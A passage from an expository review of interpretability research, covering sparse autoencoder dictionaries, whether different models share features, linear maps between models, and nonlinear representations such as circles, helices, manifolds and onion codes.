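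The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m. If C were also 1, the theorem would cover about √m features, which is 64 for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 362 for one with 131,072. The SAEs recovered far more in simulations.

The theorem about families and the earlier result on absorption are consistent because they assume different feature strengths. The earlier example gave "starts with S" and "short" the same strength, so the parent's latent could fall to exactly zero without any error. If the child can be much stronger than the parent, say 3 against 1, subtracting even half the child's strength from the parent's latent gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A latent can't be negative, so the SAE has to keep the parent active. Whether the theorem applies to real models therefore depends on how the strengths of general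 and specific features vary together, which nobody has measured directly.

### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Google's gemini-embedding-2. Both are *embedding models*, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors from 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that many features of a small SAE persist in all larger ones. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger size. Comparing latents by when they were active instead of by direction gave 60% and 66%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

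The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different data share features that are common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues split the data in two ways, once by whether a dataset drew on Wikipedia and once at random. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of dictionaries, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Principal components are a rather easy baseline to beat, because components with nearly equal variance can rotate into each other after a small change in the data. A more useful comparison would be two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts, to show how many of the mismatches come from chance.

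The third and most surprising prediction is that if a parent feature disappears through splitting as a dictionary grows, it should return in a still larger one. The researchers tested this on letters at the start of words, on geography and on biological species. At every level of the three hierarchies, recovery was best in one of the two largest dictionary sizes. In each of three Gemini SAEs, one latent best matched texts starting with "a". The table shows the share of texts with each two-letter beginning on which that latent was active.

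| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The middle dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and its general latent was mostly inactive on them. The largest had both the general latent and the specific ones.

But the largest SAEs also had more active latents per text, 128 instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. In this example, the parent seems to have vanished because the SAE had too few active latents, not because of the dictionary's size. This fits the theory, which requires the right K, although nobody knows the right K for a real model. Simply training a larger SAE may therefore not bring lost concepts back.

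### How far the theory reconciles the findings

Peng and colleagues call a latent that mixes several atomic features a *molecule*. One latent in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents is active on texts about mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues rebuilt its direction from latents of the largest SAE that represent these topics separately. Leask and colleagues had done the opposite, rebuilding latents of a large SAE from the kind found in small ones. If small and large dictionaries can each decompose the other, decomposition alone doesn't show which contains the atoms.

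The theory suggests choosing between dictionaries by how much their directions overlap. Molecules that share an atom will overlap, but true atoms should not overlap merely because they belong to the same family. In the Gemini SAE with about 32,000 latents, the directions for different word beginnings had a median cosine similarity of 0.14. In the largest SAE, the median was 0.01. By this theory, "Einstein" in Leask's dictionary could be a molecule that formed because the limit on active latents was too tight, at about 43 per token for nearly every SAE size. This explanation is plausible, but Peng and colleagues did not test GPT-2.

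The findings on random starts are less contradictory than they seem, because a common core of latents can be stable even if most of a large dictionary changes from run to run. About 2,900 of the 4,096 latents in the small dictionary persisted at every larger size, but that is only 2% of a dictionary with 131,072 latents. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller SAEs, and the latents shared by all nine dictionaries were the ones active most often. However, the new predictions concern size and data, and none isolates the effect of the random start.

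The choice of models also limits the result. An embedding is a finished summary of a text, whereas the residual stream holds intermediate results that later layers will use. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test. The postulate requires the sum of features to be exact, but the SAEs on language models discussed earlier all leave errors. The uniqueness theorem requires every combination of K features to occur. With a million features and K = 100, there are about 10⁴⁴² combinations, most of which no text will ever contain. The theory makes it reasonable to look for one dictionary. The evidence so far supports a stable core of common features, at least in two embedding models, but there is little evidence about the many rare features.

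### Do different models share their features?

If every model had its own atoms, researchers would have to redo the translation for each new model. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a more hopeful view, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text.

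In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two flaws in the evidence. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure, compares the two models' similarity scores for every pair of inputs. With a fixed number of inputs, it rises with the number of dimensions even if the models have nothing in common, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely.

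To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that each picture was paired with the wrong text, and recalculated the final score each time. If s is the real score and τ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.40, a score of 0.50 falls to 0.17.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between kernel alignment and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. They also used a local measure, which counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. As capability increased, the models shared more neighbours, but the distances between inputs did not become systematically more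 similar. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that only these neighbourhoods converge.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two measures differ both in scale and in what they compare, since one uses neighbours and the other uses distances. It tests both kinds of agreement locally and globally.

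Neither measure shows whether a linear map can translate between two models. If one model places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), the third is the nearest neighbour of the first. A second model that stretches the vertical axis tenfold places them at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 5), so the second input is now the nearest. A matrix translates perfectly between these models, although both the distances and the nearest neighbours differ. Conversely, gently bending a sheet of points leaves their neighbours the same, but no linear map will flatten it again.

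Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features more directly. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained one sparse autoencoder on three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained to classify images. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all three shared the same 6,144 latents. At each training step, they picked a model at random, encoded its activations, and used the decoders to reconstruct the activations of all three models from the result. This favors latents that stand for something all three models represent.

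More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in each model, including latents for colours, curves and dog faces. The hundred or so that contributed most to the rebuilt activations responded to the same image patches in all three models at least half the time. But Thasarathan and colleagues found matches for only 23–38% of the universal latents in SAEs trained separately on each model, even with a generous cut-off of 0.5. So training one SAE on several models produces another dictionary, and the method favours shared concepts by design. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that such methods align concepts only by their position in the list of latents, while each model keeps its own encoder and decoder.

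Peng and colleagues compared separately trained dictionaries, which avoids the built-in preference for agreement. About 11,000 pairs of latents from their largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, or 8% of each dictionary, had activation strengths that correlated at 0.7 or above. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 raised the number of pairs to 27,000. The matches include latents for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and plants of the genus *Astragalus*, so the overlap isn't limited to broad topics.

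### Linear maps from one model to another

Two models could share all their features and still have no linear map between them. Suppose the first stores three features along the 120° directions from the earlier example, which add up to zero, and the second stores them along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (0, 1). No matrix can send the first three directions to the second three, for the same reason that none could read all three features. Adding a constant vector again only moves the error to inputs with no active feature. With superposition, a successful linear map therefore shows that two models also arrange their features in similar ways.

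In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) tried to use such maps to avoid training and labelling an SAE for every model. Their "atlas" was a labelled SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents. They ran 500,000 passages through Gemma and a second model, recorded the strongest activation of each atlas latent and each coordinate of the second model in every passage, and fitted a matrix T between the two sets of numbers. To look for chess in the second model, they made a vector with the atlas's chess latent set to 1 and the others set to 0, and multiplied it by T. This gave them a direction in the second model without any labelled examples of chess.

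The best T came from *orthogonal Procrustes*, a method that allows only rotations and reflections. Puri and colleagues tested it in three ways:

1. They ranked passages by the translated direction and checked whether passages that activated the original latent came first. Average precision, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.36–0.49 for models from the GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama families. Chance was 0.046.
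2. They wrote passages to fit the descriptions of 454 units in Llama, used Gemma's latents to summarise the passages, and translated the summary into Llama. The right unit nearly always came first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97.
3. They added translated directions to a model's activations as it wrote. Adding them at several layers of Llama at once achieved 85% of the possible increase in text about the chosen concept, compared with under 2% for random directions. In GPT-2 the figure was 24%.

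The second result looks much better than the first because the second test was easier. Puri and colleagues had kept only units with reliable descriptions, while the first test used randomly chosen latents. An average precision below 0.5 is far above chance, but it would make for a poor detector. The fitting method also mattered. Ordinary linear regression scored only 0.03 on the second test, although it could in principle have found the same matrix, since every rotation is a linear map.

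A small experiment from 2026 used a linear map to translate latent directions from one language model to another. Anthropic had released language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-27B. An independent experimenter fitted a linear map from a layer of Qwen to a layer of Gemma using 800 sentences, applied it to the directions of 45 Qwen latents, and used Gemma's describer to describe the results. The experimenter then measured how similar each description was to the one Qwen's describer gave for the same latent, and subtracted its average similarity to the descriptions of the other latents. The difference averaged 0.16, and 0.21 when the experimenter mixed in an average Gemma activation to make the input look more natural. A difference of zero would have meant that the map had preserved nothing specific to each latent.

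The meaning often carried over, but it sometimes changed. A latent for food and recipes became one for preparing mushrooms in Gemma, and someone who had only the translated description would have had no reason to doubt it. Some drift is unsurprising, since Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions and 800 sentences can't determine the whole matrix. A regression with a penalty on large weights did better than a rotation, the reverse of what Puri and colleagues found, so it isn't settled how best to fit such maps. The experiment shows that the method can work, but one pair of models and 45 latents are too few to establish how often it does.

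### Agreement between models is not agreement with people

Even if all language models shared one dictionary, it wouldn't follow that the dictionary contains human concepts. The models could share it because they learn from overlapping collections of text, mostly with the same basic design and training objective. The two embedding models have these similarities too, and Peng and colleagues trained both sets of SAEs on texts that Nemotron's developers had used for fine-tuning.

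Peng and colleagues suggest a deeper reason for agreement. People and models may both need to describe many situations with few concepts at a time, and the uniqueness theorem implies that this leaves little choice about which concepts to use. They mention lists of words, such as "river", "red" and "to drink", that occur in nearly all human languages. But the theorem compares dictionaries for one fixed representation, so it doesn't show that two different minds represent the same features. Peng and colleagues offer that only as a hypothesis.

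Critics of the Platonic hypothesis argue that models converge because they learn from similar data. Photographs, text and code record the world at a human scale, and people chose what to record. Defenders reply that convergence should appear once models learn from everything, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. The critics answer that people also built the instruments that collect this data and chose where to point them. They add that physics uses different concepts at different scales, and that even the standard molecular account of heat requires someone to decide which arrangements of molecules count as the same state. The theorem about temperature in the first section shows that some concepts are hard to avoid, but it doesn't show how many.

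The critics' explanation is in one way encouraging for today's language models, since a model that learned from what people wrote is more likely to have concepts that people recognise. But it means that a second model trained on similar text adds little independent evidence. Agreement between vision and language models is somewhat better evidence because their data differ more, though people took the photographs and wrote the captions.

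Relying on agreement also has practical drawbacks. If a latent for deception in a shared atlas misses some kinds of deception, every model's translation through that atlas will miss them too. And a dictionary of shared concepts leaves out whatever is peculiar to one model. Thasarathan and colleagues found latents that were active only in DINOv2, for lines converging on a vanishing point and for tilted views of a scene. People could recognise these, but they may not recognise every feature that only one model has, and an auditor may have more reason to worry about those features than about the ones all models share.

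## Where does the linear description fail?

When we match dictionaries entry by entry, we assume that each feature is a single direction with a single strength, but some features aren't. In the mildest cases, a feature needs two or three directions, and a linear map can still read it. In the worst case, no linear map can read the feature, though researchers have found this only in small networks.

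### The week as a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models place the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and Monday lies at an angle of 0°. Each later day then lies 360°/7 ≈ 51.4° further round:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
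| First coordinate | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

Linear readout works well here. A matrix with two rows can read both coordinates from the activation, and together they determine the day. A single direction is enough to detect a given day. For example, the activation's component along Thursday's direction is 1 for Thursday, 0.62 for Wednesday and Friday, and negative for the other four days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Thursday.

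However, no single direction puts all seven days in order. The component along any direction rises for half of the circle and falls for the other half, so at most four consecutive days can be in the right order. A threshold also can't pick out "Monday or Thursday", because a straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, and the days on each arc are always consecutive. It can pick out "Saturday or Sunday" because those days are adjacent.

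These limits apply to the plane of the circle. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, and if the seven days don't lie exactly in one plane, a probe can use the small differences outside it to separate any group of days from the rest. A successful probe for "Monday or Thursday" would therefore not rule out the circle.

When the days of the week lie on a circle, "one day later" is a rotation by 51.4°. It can't be a fixed displacement v, like the relations in word analogies, because seven steps must lead back to the start, so 7v = 0 and v is zero. A rotation is multiplication by a matrix, which Hernandez and colleagues also used for relations between facts. "One day later" is therefore still a linear map, but adding a single steering vector can't move every day to the next.

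Any two directions span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test of whether a plane holds one feature or two. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never occur together, like breeds of dog, each of which could have its own direction. Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers measured degrees of reducibility, using how much information one coordinate gives about the other and the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around some line.

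Engels and colleagues then sorted the directions in a GPT-2 SAE's dictionary into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity and ranked the clusters by these measures. The clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 28. They found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

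Lee and colleagues list the circles among the counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, but whether they count depends on how "linear" is defined. Engels and colleagues accept that a circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and reject only the claim that the subspace has one dimension. Concepts can also still combine by addition, if each may contribute a point in its own plane instead of a multiple of one vector.

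### Do models use the circle?

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 correctly. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143.

The researchers recorded the activation at the name of the day, reduced it to its five main components, and fitted a linear map from these to the circle. They then replaced the original day's point on the circle with another day's. They also set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts, so that later layers could not recover the original day from the rest of the activation. In the early layers, this edit changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day.

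They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle represents the day. They then repeated the edits at layer 8 using the plane found from the SAE clusters, without fitting a new one to the prompts. This worked nearly as well at that layer, and much better when they used the same plane at layer 6.

This is good evidence that later layers read the day from the circle, but weaker evidence that they calculate by rotating it. GPT-2 has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about what guessing would give. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also cites a finding by Feucht and colleagues that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the calculation. Editing the circle would still change such a model's answer, because it would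 change the day the calculation starts from.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers repeat in one way and grow in another, and a helix has room for both. For example, a helix could place the number n at

(n, cos 36n°, sin 36n°).

The first coordinate gives the size of the number. The other two trace a circle once every ten numbers, so together they give the number's last digit. A linear map can read all three coordinates.

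*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a generalised helix of this kind in three mid-sized language models. The paper's interventions are strong evidence that the models use the helix for addition and subtraction, and it also plays some part in multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. In the example above, 7 lies at 252° and 8 at 288°. These add up to 540°, which is the same angle as 180°, the position for a last digit of 5.

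Adding angles requires more than a linear map, because the formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B multiplies coordinates of the two numbers. So a linear map can translate the two numbers and their sum, but not the step that computes the sum.

The helix also complicates steering. If we raise the first coordinate from 7 to 10 and leave the others unchanged, the activation represents a number of size 10 whose last digit is 7. No such number exists, so we can't predict what the later layers will do with it. To steer correctly, we have to add a vector that changes the size and also apply a rotation that changes the digit.

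### A ring or seven spokes?

The circle suggests that a model could represent something between Monday and Tuesday. The circle supports Engels's argument more strongly if the model does this. If the feature consists of exactly seven points, a line through any two of them contains 2/7 of the data, so the feature is partly reducible by Engels's second measure. A continuous ring would be less reducible by that measure.

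Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version lay slightly towards Sunday and the late one slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues tested this interpretation in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. The times shifted the days around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were at least 44° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The hour had its own direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the week, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane.

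The model then completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway towards the next day along the ring changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length outside the plane, along the direction from early to late, changed it by one to two hours.

Positions between days don't seem to represent uncertainty either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed close to one of the two days' directions and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. Their distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller when the sentence gave both days equal weight than when it named one day with certainty.

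In ordinary web text, much of the scatter among activations for the same day came from a shift that all seven days usually shared within a passage. The researchers found this shift by replacing the day in each passage with each of the other six. Subtracting it reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, and the activations, which had appeared to fill the gaps between days, formed seven separate clusters.

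Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation round the ring at layer 2 in equal steps. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. Small changes had the least effect along seven "spokes" running outward through the days, which fits earlier findings that models are less sensitive to changes in activations they normally produce. They caution that nobody fully understands this link, and that the output scores for the names of days account for much, but not all, of the pattern.

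Other researchers had steered around the same ring near the output and found smooth changes, but smoothness there is weak evidence of a continuous concept. In the last layer, the log-odds between two words are a linear function of the activation, so moving in a straight line between any two activations changes the odds smoothly, whether or not the points between them mean anything.

For translation, representing the days of the week as seven separate directions works better than representing them as a circle. People also treat the days as seven separate categories, so seven thresholds, one for each direction, can translate the whole concept. Another direction translates the time of day. However, Gupta and colleagues tested a concept with only seven values, and not concepts such as colour, which has real values in between.

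### When the features are curves and surfaces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of shapes in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A *manifold* here is a smooth curve or surface in activation space along which a concept's values lie in a meaningful order. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found curves for temperature, age and the formality of a text, a helix for years, and a bowl-shaped surface for about 900 colours, with hue changing around the bowl.

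Curvature alone doesn't prevent a linear readout. On a quarter of a circle, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the second coordinate keeps increasing, so one direction puts every point in order, although not at equal intervals. This fails when a curve turns back on itself, as a full circle does. A linear map can still read a point's coordinates in the space that contains the curve, and a person who knows the curve's shape can use them to work out the point's position along it.

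Finding the curve without labels is harder. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, one from each manifold that is active for the input. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this is the ordinary weighted sum of directions that SAEs assume. For curved manifolds, they distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent the sum:

- *Capture*: a small, fixed group of latents serves as a coordinate system for the whole manifold.
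- *Shattering*: each latent covers its own part of the manifold, and different points activate different latents.
- *Dilution*: many latents cover overlapping parts of different sizes, and no small group accounts for the whole.

The circle of days illustrates the first two. Four latents along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) capture the circle. Tuesday activates the first at strength 0.62 and the third at 0.78, and the other days use the same four latents in different proportions. A shattered dictionary has seven latents, one for each day, and Tuesday activates only its own, at strength 1.

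Sparsity favours the shattered version because it represents Tuesday with one active latent instead of two, and with a total strength of 1 instead of 1.40. The same incentive causes absorption. Shattering does little harm to a concept with seven values, since a person would also want seven entries, but it splits a single continuous concept such as temperature into an arbitrary number of pieces.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible if the dictionary contains as many suitable latents as the manifold has dimensions, the dictionary's directions don't overlap too much, and the SAE reconstructs the activations accurately. For a circle in a plane, that means two latents. But their proof uses an idealised encoder that searches for the right latents and may give them negative strengths. An SAE with a ReLU can't produce negative strengths. Two directions with positive strengths cover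 less than half of a plane, so such an SAE needs at least three latents for a full circle around the origin.

### The three regimes in simulated and real data

To see when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built data from 48 known shapes, with six versions each of eight types, including circles, spheres, doughnut surfaces, Möbius strips and helices. They placed the shapes in a 128-dimensional space and made each activation by summing points from four of them and adding a little noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, varying the number of active latents from 3 to 25.

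SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. Very sparse SAEs broke the shapes into pieces, and SAEs with many more active latents diluted them. So whether a shape appears in the dictionary as one unit depends on how sparse the researcher makes the SAE.

The test on Llama-3.1-8B used five SAE designs, including TopK and JumpReLU, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each manifold, the researchers added latents one at a time, starting with the most helpful, and measured how much of the manifold's variance the latents together explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which showed that the real SAEs were in the dilution regime. Under capture, about two latents would have been enough for a simple curve.

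Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must still preserve their geometry, and that the problem is how it organises that geometry into latents. Some latents are useful to people. On the manifold of years, many respond to the last digit and others to the decade, which matches how people write years. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, where much of the team works, describes a latent for cold weather at one end of the temperature curve and one for extreme heat at the other. These also match everyday words, but someone who reads only the two labels won't learn that the model represents temperature as a single quantity.

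The latents can be much harder to piece together. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows a manifold that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An SAE needed 23 latents to reconstruct it. The automatic labels for those latents include the word "correlation", words beginning with "Port", the token "Horde", names of parties in court cases, boundaries between XML tags, and descriptions of triangles.

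Of the 23 labels, 17 concern words or names that contain the letters "or", so Goodfire slightly overstates the case when it describes the pieces as apparently unrelated. A careful reader might guess that the latents had to do with spelling or sound, but not that the model had arranged the words by rhyme. The other six labels would mislead the reader. The labels may each be accurate, but the translation still fails in this example because each label describes a single latent and the concept belongs to the whole group.

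### Looking for groups of latents

If the concept belongs to a group of latents, researchers need a way to find that group. Engels and colleagues grouped latents that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this often fails, because the latents that capture a plane may be perpendicular, and latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions.

One method for finding latents that belong to the same manifold uses a model from physics to analyze which latents are active together. The model gives each pair of latents a coupling, which measures how activity in one affects the chance of activity in the other, after allowing for all the other latents. The coupling is positive if the chance rises and negative if it falls. Capture produces positive couplings because the whole group is active together, while shattering produces negative ones because only one member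 of the group is active at a time. Strong couplings of either sign therefore suggest that two latents belong to the same manifold.

In a small test with nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the groups clearly, but similarity of direction did not. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered several known manifolds and found one the researchers hadn't been looking for, which represents how imprecise a scientific measurement is. They regard the method as a workaround because it handles latents that belong to several manifolds poorly.

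Manifolds may also partly explain why dictionaries differ. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs, the directions of the latents matched poorly, but the SAEs' responses to points on a single manifold matched strongly. This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that several runs can recover the same subspace and divide it differently. Both results suggest that groups of latents are more stable units for translation than single latents.

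### Steering along a curve

The most direct evidence that the shape of activations matters for intervention comes from a toy model. Goodfire trained a network on a simulation called "mountain car", in which a car drives up and down the sides of a valley. Given a picture of the car and a command to accelerate left or right, the network predicts the next picture. Its activations for different positions of the car lie along a long curve, where neighbouring points represent neighbouring positions.

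The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the string. As they moved an activation along this curve, the car in the predicted pictures moved smoothly up and down the hill. They then moved the activation between the same positions in a straight line, as ordinary steering does. The pictures became garbled where the line passed through regions that the network never uses. Some lines crossed another part of the string, and the car jumped to the position corresponding to that part.

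A single direction does not describe position, even though position is a single number. A steering vector computed from two positions leads correctly from the first to the second, but it fails between them and when added to a third position. For example, in the circle of days, the vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding it to Friday gives (−2.80, 0), which is nearly three times as far from the centre as any day.

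Bhalla and colleagues moved activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B along the manifolds, from one average activation to the next. Moving along the temperature curve, for example, gradually changed the model's description of the weather, which shows that the manifolds affect behaviour. They also suggest that curvature explains why steering with single latents often works badly, because a latent that covers one patch of a curve pushes the activation off the curve. This is plausible, but a poor choice of latents could also explain the failures, as Arad and colleagues argued about AxBench.

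### Position stored as size

In all the examples so far, a linear map can read coordinates from the activation, and a person can work out the concept from those coordinates. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a code for which this is impossible.

One study examined gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and stores its memory in a single vector. The networks had to read a sequence of up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 possible ones, and repeat it. The researchers expected the networks to store each position in its own subspace, so that the third token, for example, would always be in the same few dimensions. The larger networks did this. The smallest ones used the same directions for every position and encoded position in the vector's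 magnitude, with later tokens stored at smaller magnitudes.

A small example shows why no linear readout can separate the positions. Let the token "a" have the direction (1, 0) and "b" the direction (0, 1). The network stores the first token at size 1 and the second at size 0.1, and adds them:

| Sequence | Stored vector |
|---|---|
| a a | (1.1, 0) |
| a b | (1, 0.1) |
| b a | (0.1, 1) |
| b b | (0, 1.1) |

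A threshold on a linear function can identify the first token, which is "a" whenever the first coordinate is the larger one, but it can't identify the second. All four vectors lie on one straight line, and in the order of the table the second token is a, b, a, b. Along a line, a linear function can only rise, fall or stay the same, so a threshold divides the four sequences into at most two blocks and can't separate the first and third from the second and fourth.

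Projecting onto a subspace doesn't help either, because both positions use the same directions. Any subspace that contains information about the second token also contains the first token at ten times the size.

The network itself avoids this problem by removing one token at a time. It outputs the token stored with the largest size, receives that token back as its next input, and subtracts it from its memory. From (1, 0.1), it outputs "a", subtracts it to leave (0, 0.1), and then outputs "b". Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation* because the network removes the tokens in layers.

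They tested the idea by trying to change one token in the memory and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. One edit replaced the contents of a linear subspace fitted to that token's position. A second replaced the contents of subspaces fitted to pairs of neighbouring tokens. The onion edit added the new token's vector minus the old token's, scaled for the position. In the example above, adding 0.1 × (1, −1) changes the second token from "b" to "a" whatever the first token is.

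| Size of the network's memory | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit to one position's subspace | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Edit to subspaces for pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeat nearly every sequence, but neither linear method explains how. The onion edit works on them, but it also works on the large networks, which do have linear subspaces, so its success doesn't by itself show that a network lacks a linear code. The case for an onion representation in the smallest networks depends on both the failure of the linear edits and the success of the onion edit.

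This is an unusual combination of the three claims from the first section. Composition holds, because the memory is a sum of token vectors. Intervention by adding a vector also works if one knows which token to replace, but one generally can't know that because readout fails. An ordinary nonlinear probe also failed on the networks with 64 dimensions when it had to predict the whole sequence at once. Only probes that removed the tokens one by one succeeded.

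Lack of space is probably part of the cause. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many to keep well apart in 64 dimensions, while the onion needs only 30 directions. But networks of the same size learned a linear code when they didn't receive their own output as input, presumably because they had no way to peel off the onion's layers.

The finding by Csordás and colleagues refutes the claim that neural networks always represent features as directions, but it provides little evidence about how often large models do otherwise. They tested no transformers, and their larger networks used linear subspaces. An onion representation also suits only memories that a network reads in a fixed order. However, Csordás and colleagues note that a large language model has to fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream, so it may be under similar pressure.

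### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Researchers found the circles, helices and onions by looking for them or by studying tasks simple enough to work out completely. They can estimate how much else a linear description misses by examining the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, which some call the SAE's *dark matter*.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) splits a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error into a linear and a nonlinear part. It fits a linear map that predicts the error vector from the activation. The map's prediction is the linear part, and the remainder is the nonlinear part.

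This split exists because a missing feature tends to leave a linear error. If the dictionary lacks a direction v that is perpendicular to all the others, the SAE leaves out exactly (v·h)v, a linear function of h. A larger dictionary could add this direction and remove the error.

A curved feature leaves a different kind of error. Suppose activations could lie anywhere on the circle of days, and an SAE with one active latent had seven latents spaced evenly around it. The error would be zero at each latent and 0.43 halfway between two of them, so it would rise and fall seven times per turn. A linear function rises and falls only once per turn, so it can't match this pattern.

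The researchers trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a Gemma SAE with about 16,000 latents. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less accurately and had less interpretable latents. The size of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the activation. The researchers infer that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger SAE would learn.

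The nonlinear part of the error need not consist of nonlinear features. Even if a model represented everything as directions, a one-pass encoder would still make nonlinear errors when several features overlap, as in the earlier example of three directions in a plane. The split shows that a larger SAE of the same kind may not remove all of the error, but we cannot tell from it whether the fault lies in the model's representation or in the SAE.

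### Do interactions need their own terms?

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that the linear description omits how features combine. "Surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. A weighted sum gives "surprise" the same contribution in both cases. Claflin argues that a network represents such combinations in addition to the separate features, and that an SAE needs extra terms for them.

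The simplest such term is the product of two latents' strengths, fᵢfⱼ, which is nonzero only when both latents are active. A dictionary of 50,000 latents has about 1.25 billion pairs, too many to give each its own direction. Claflin therefore gave each latent a list of 300 numbers and computed every pair's contribution from these lists.

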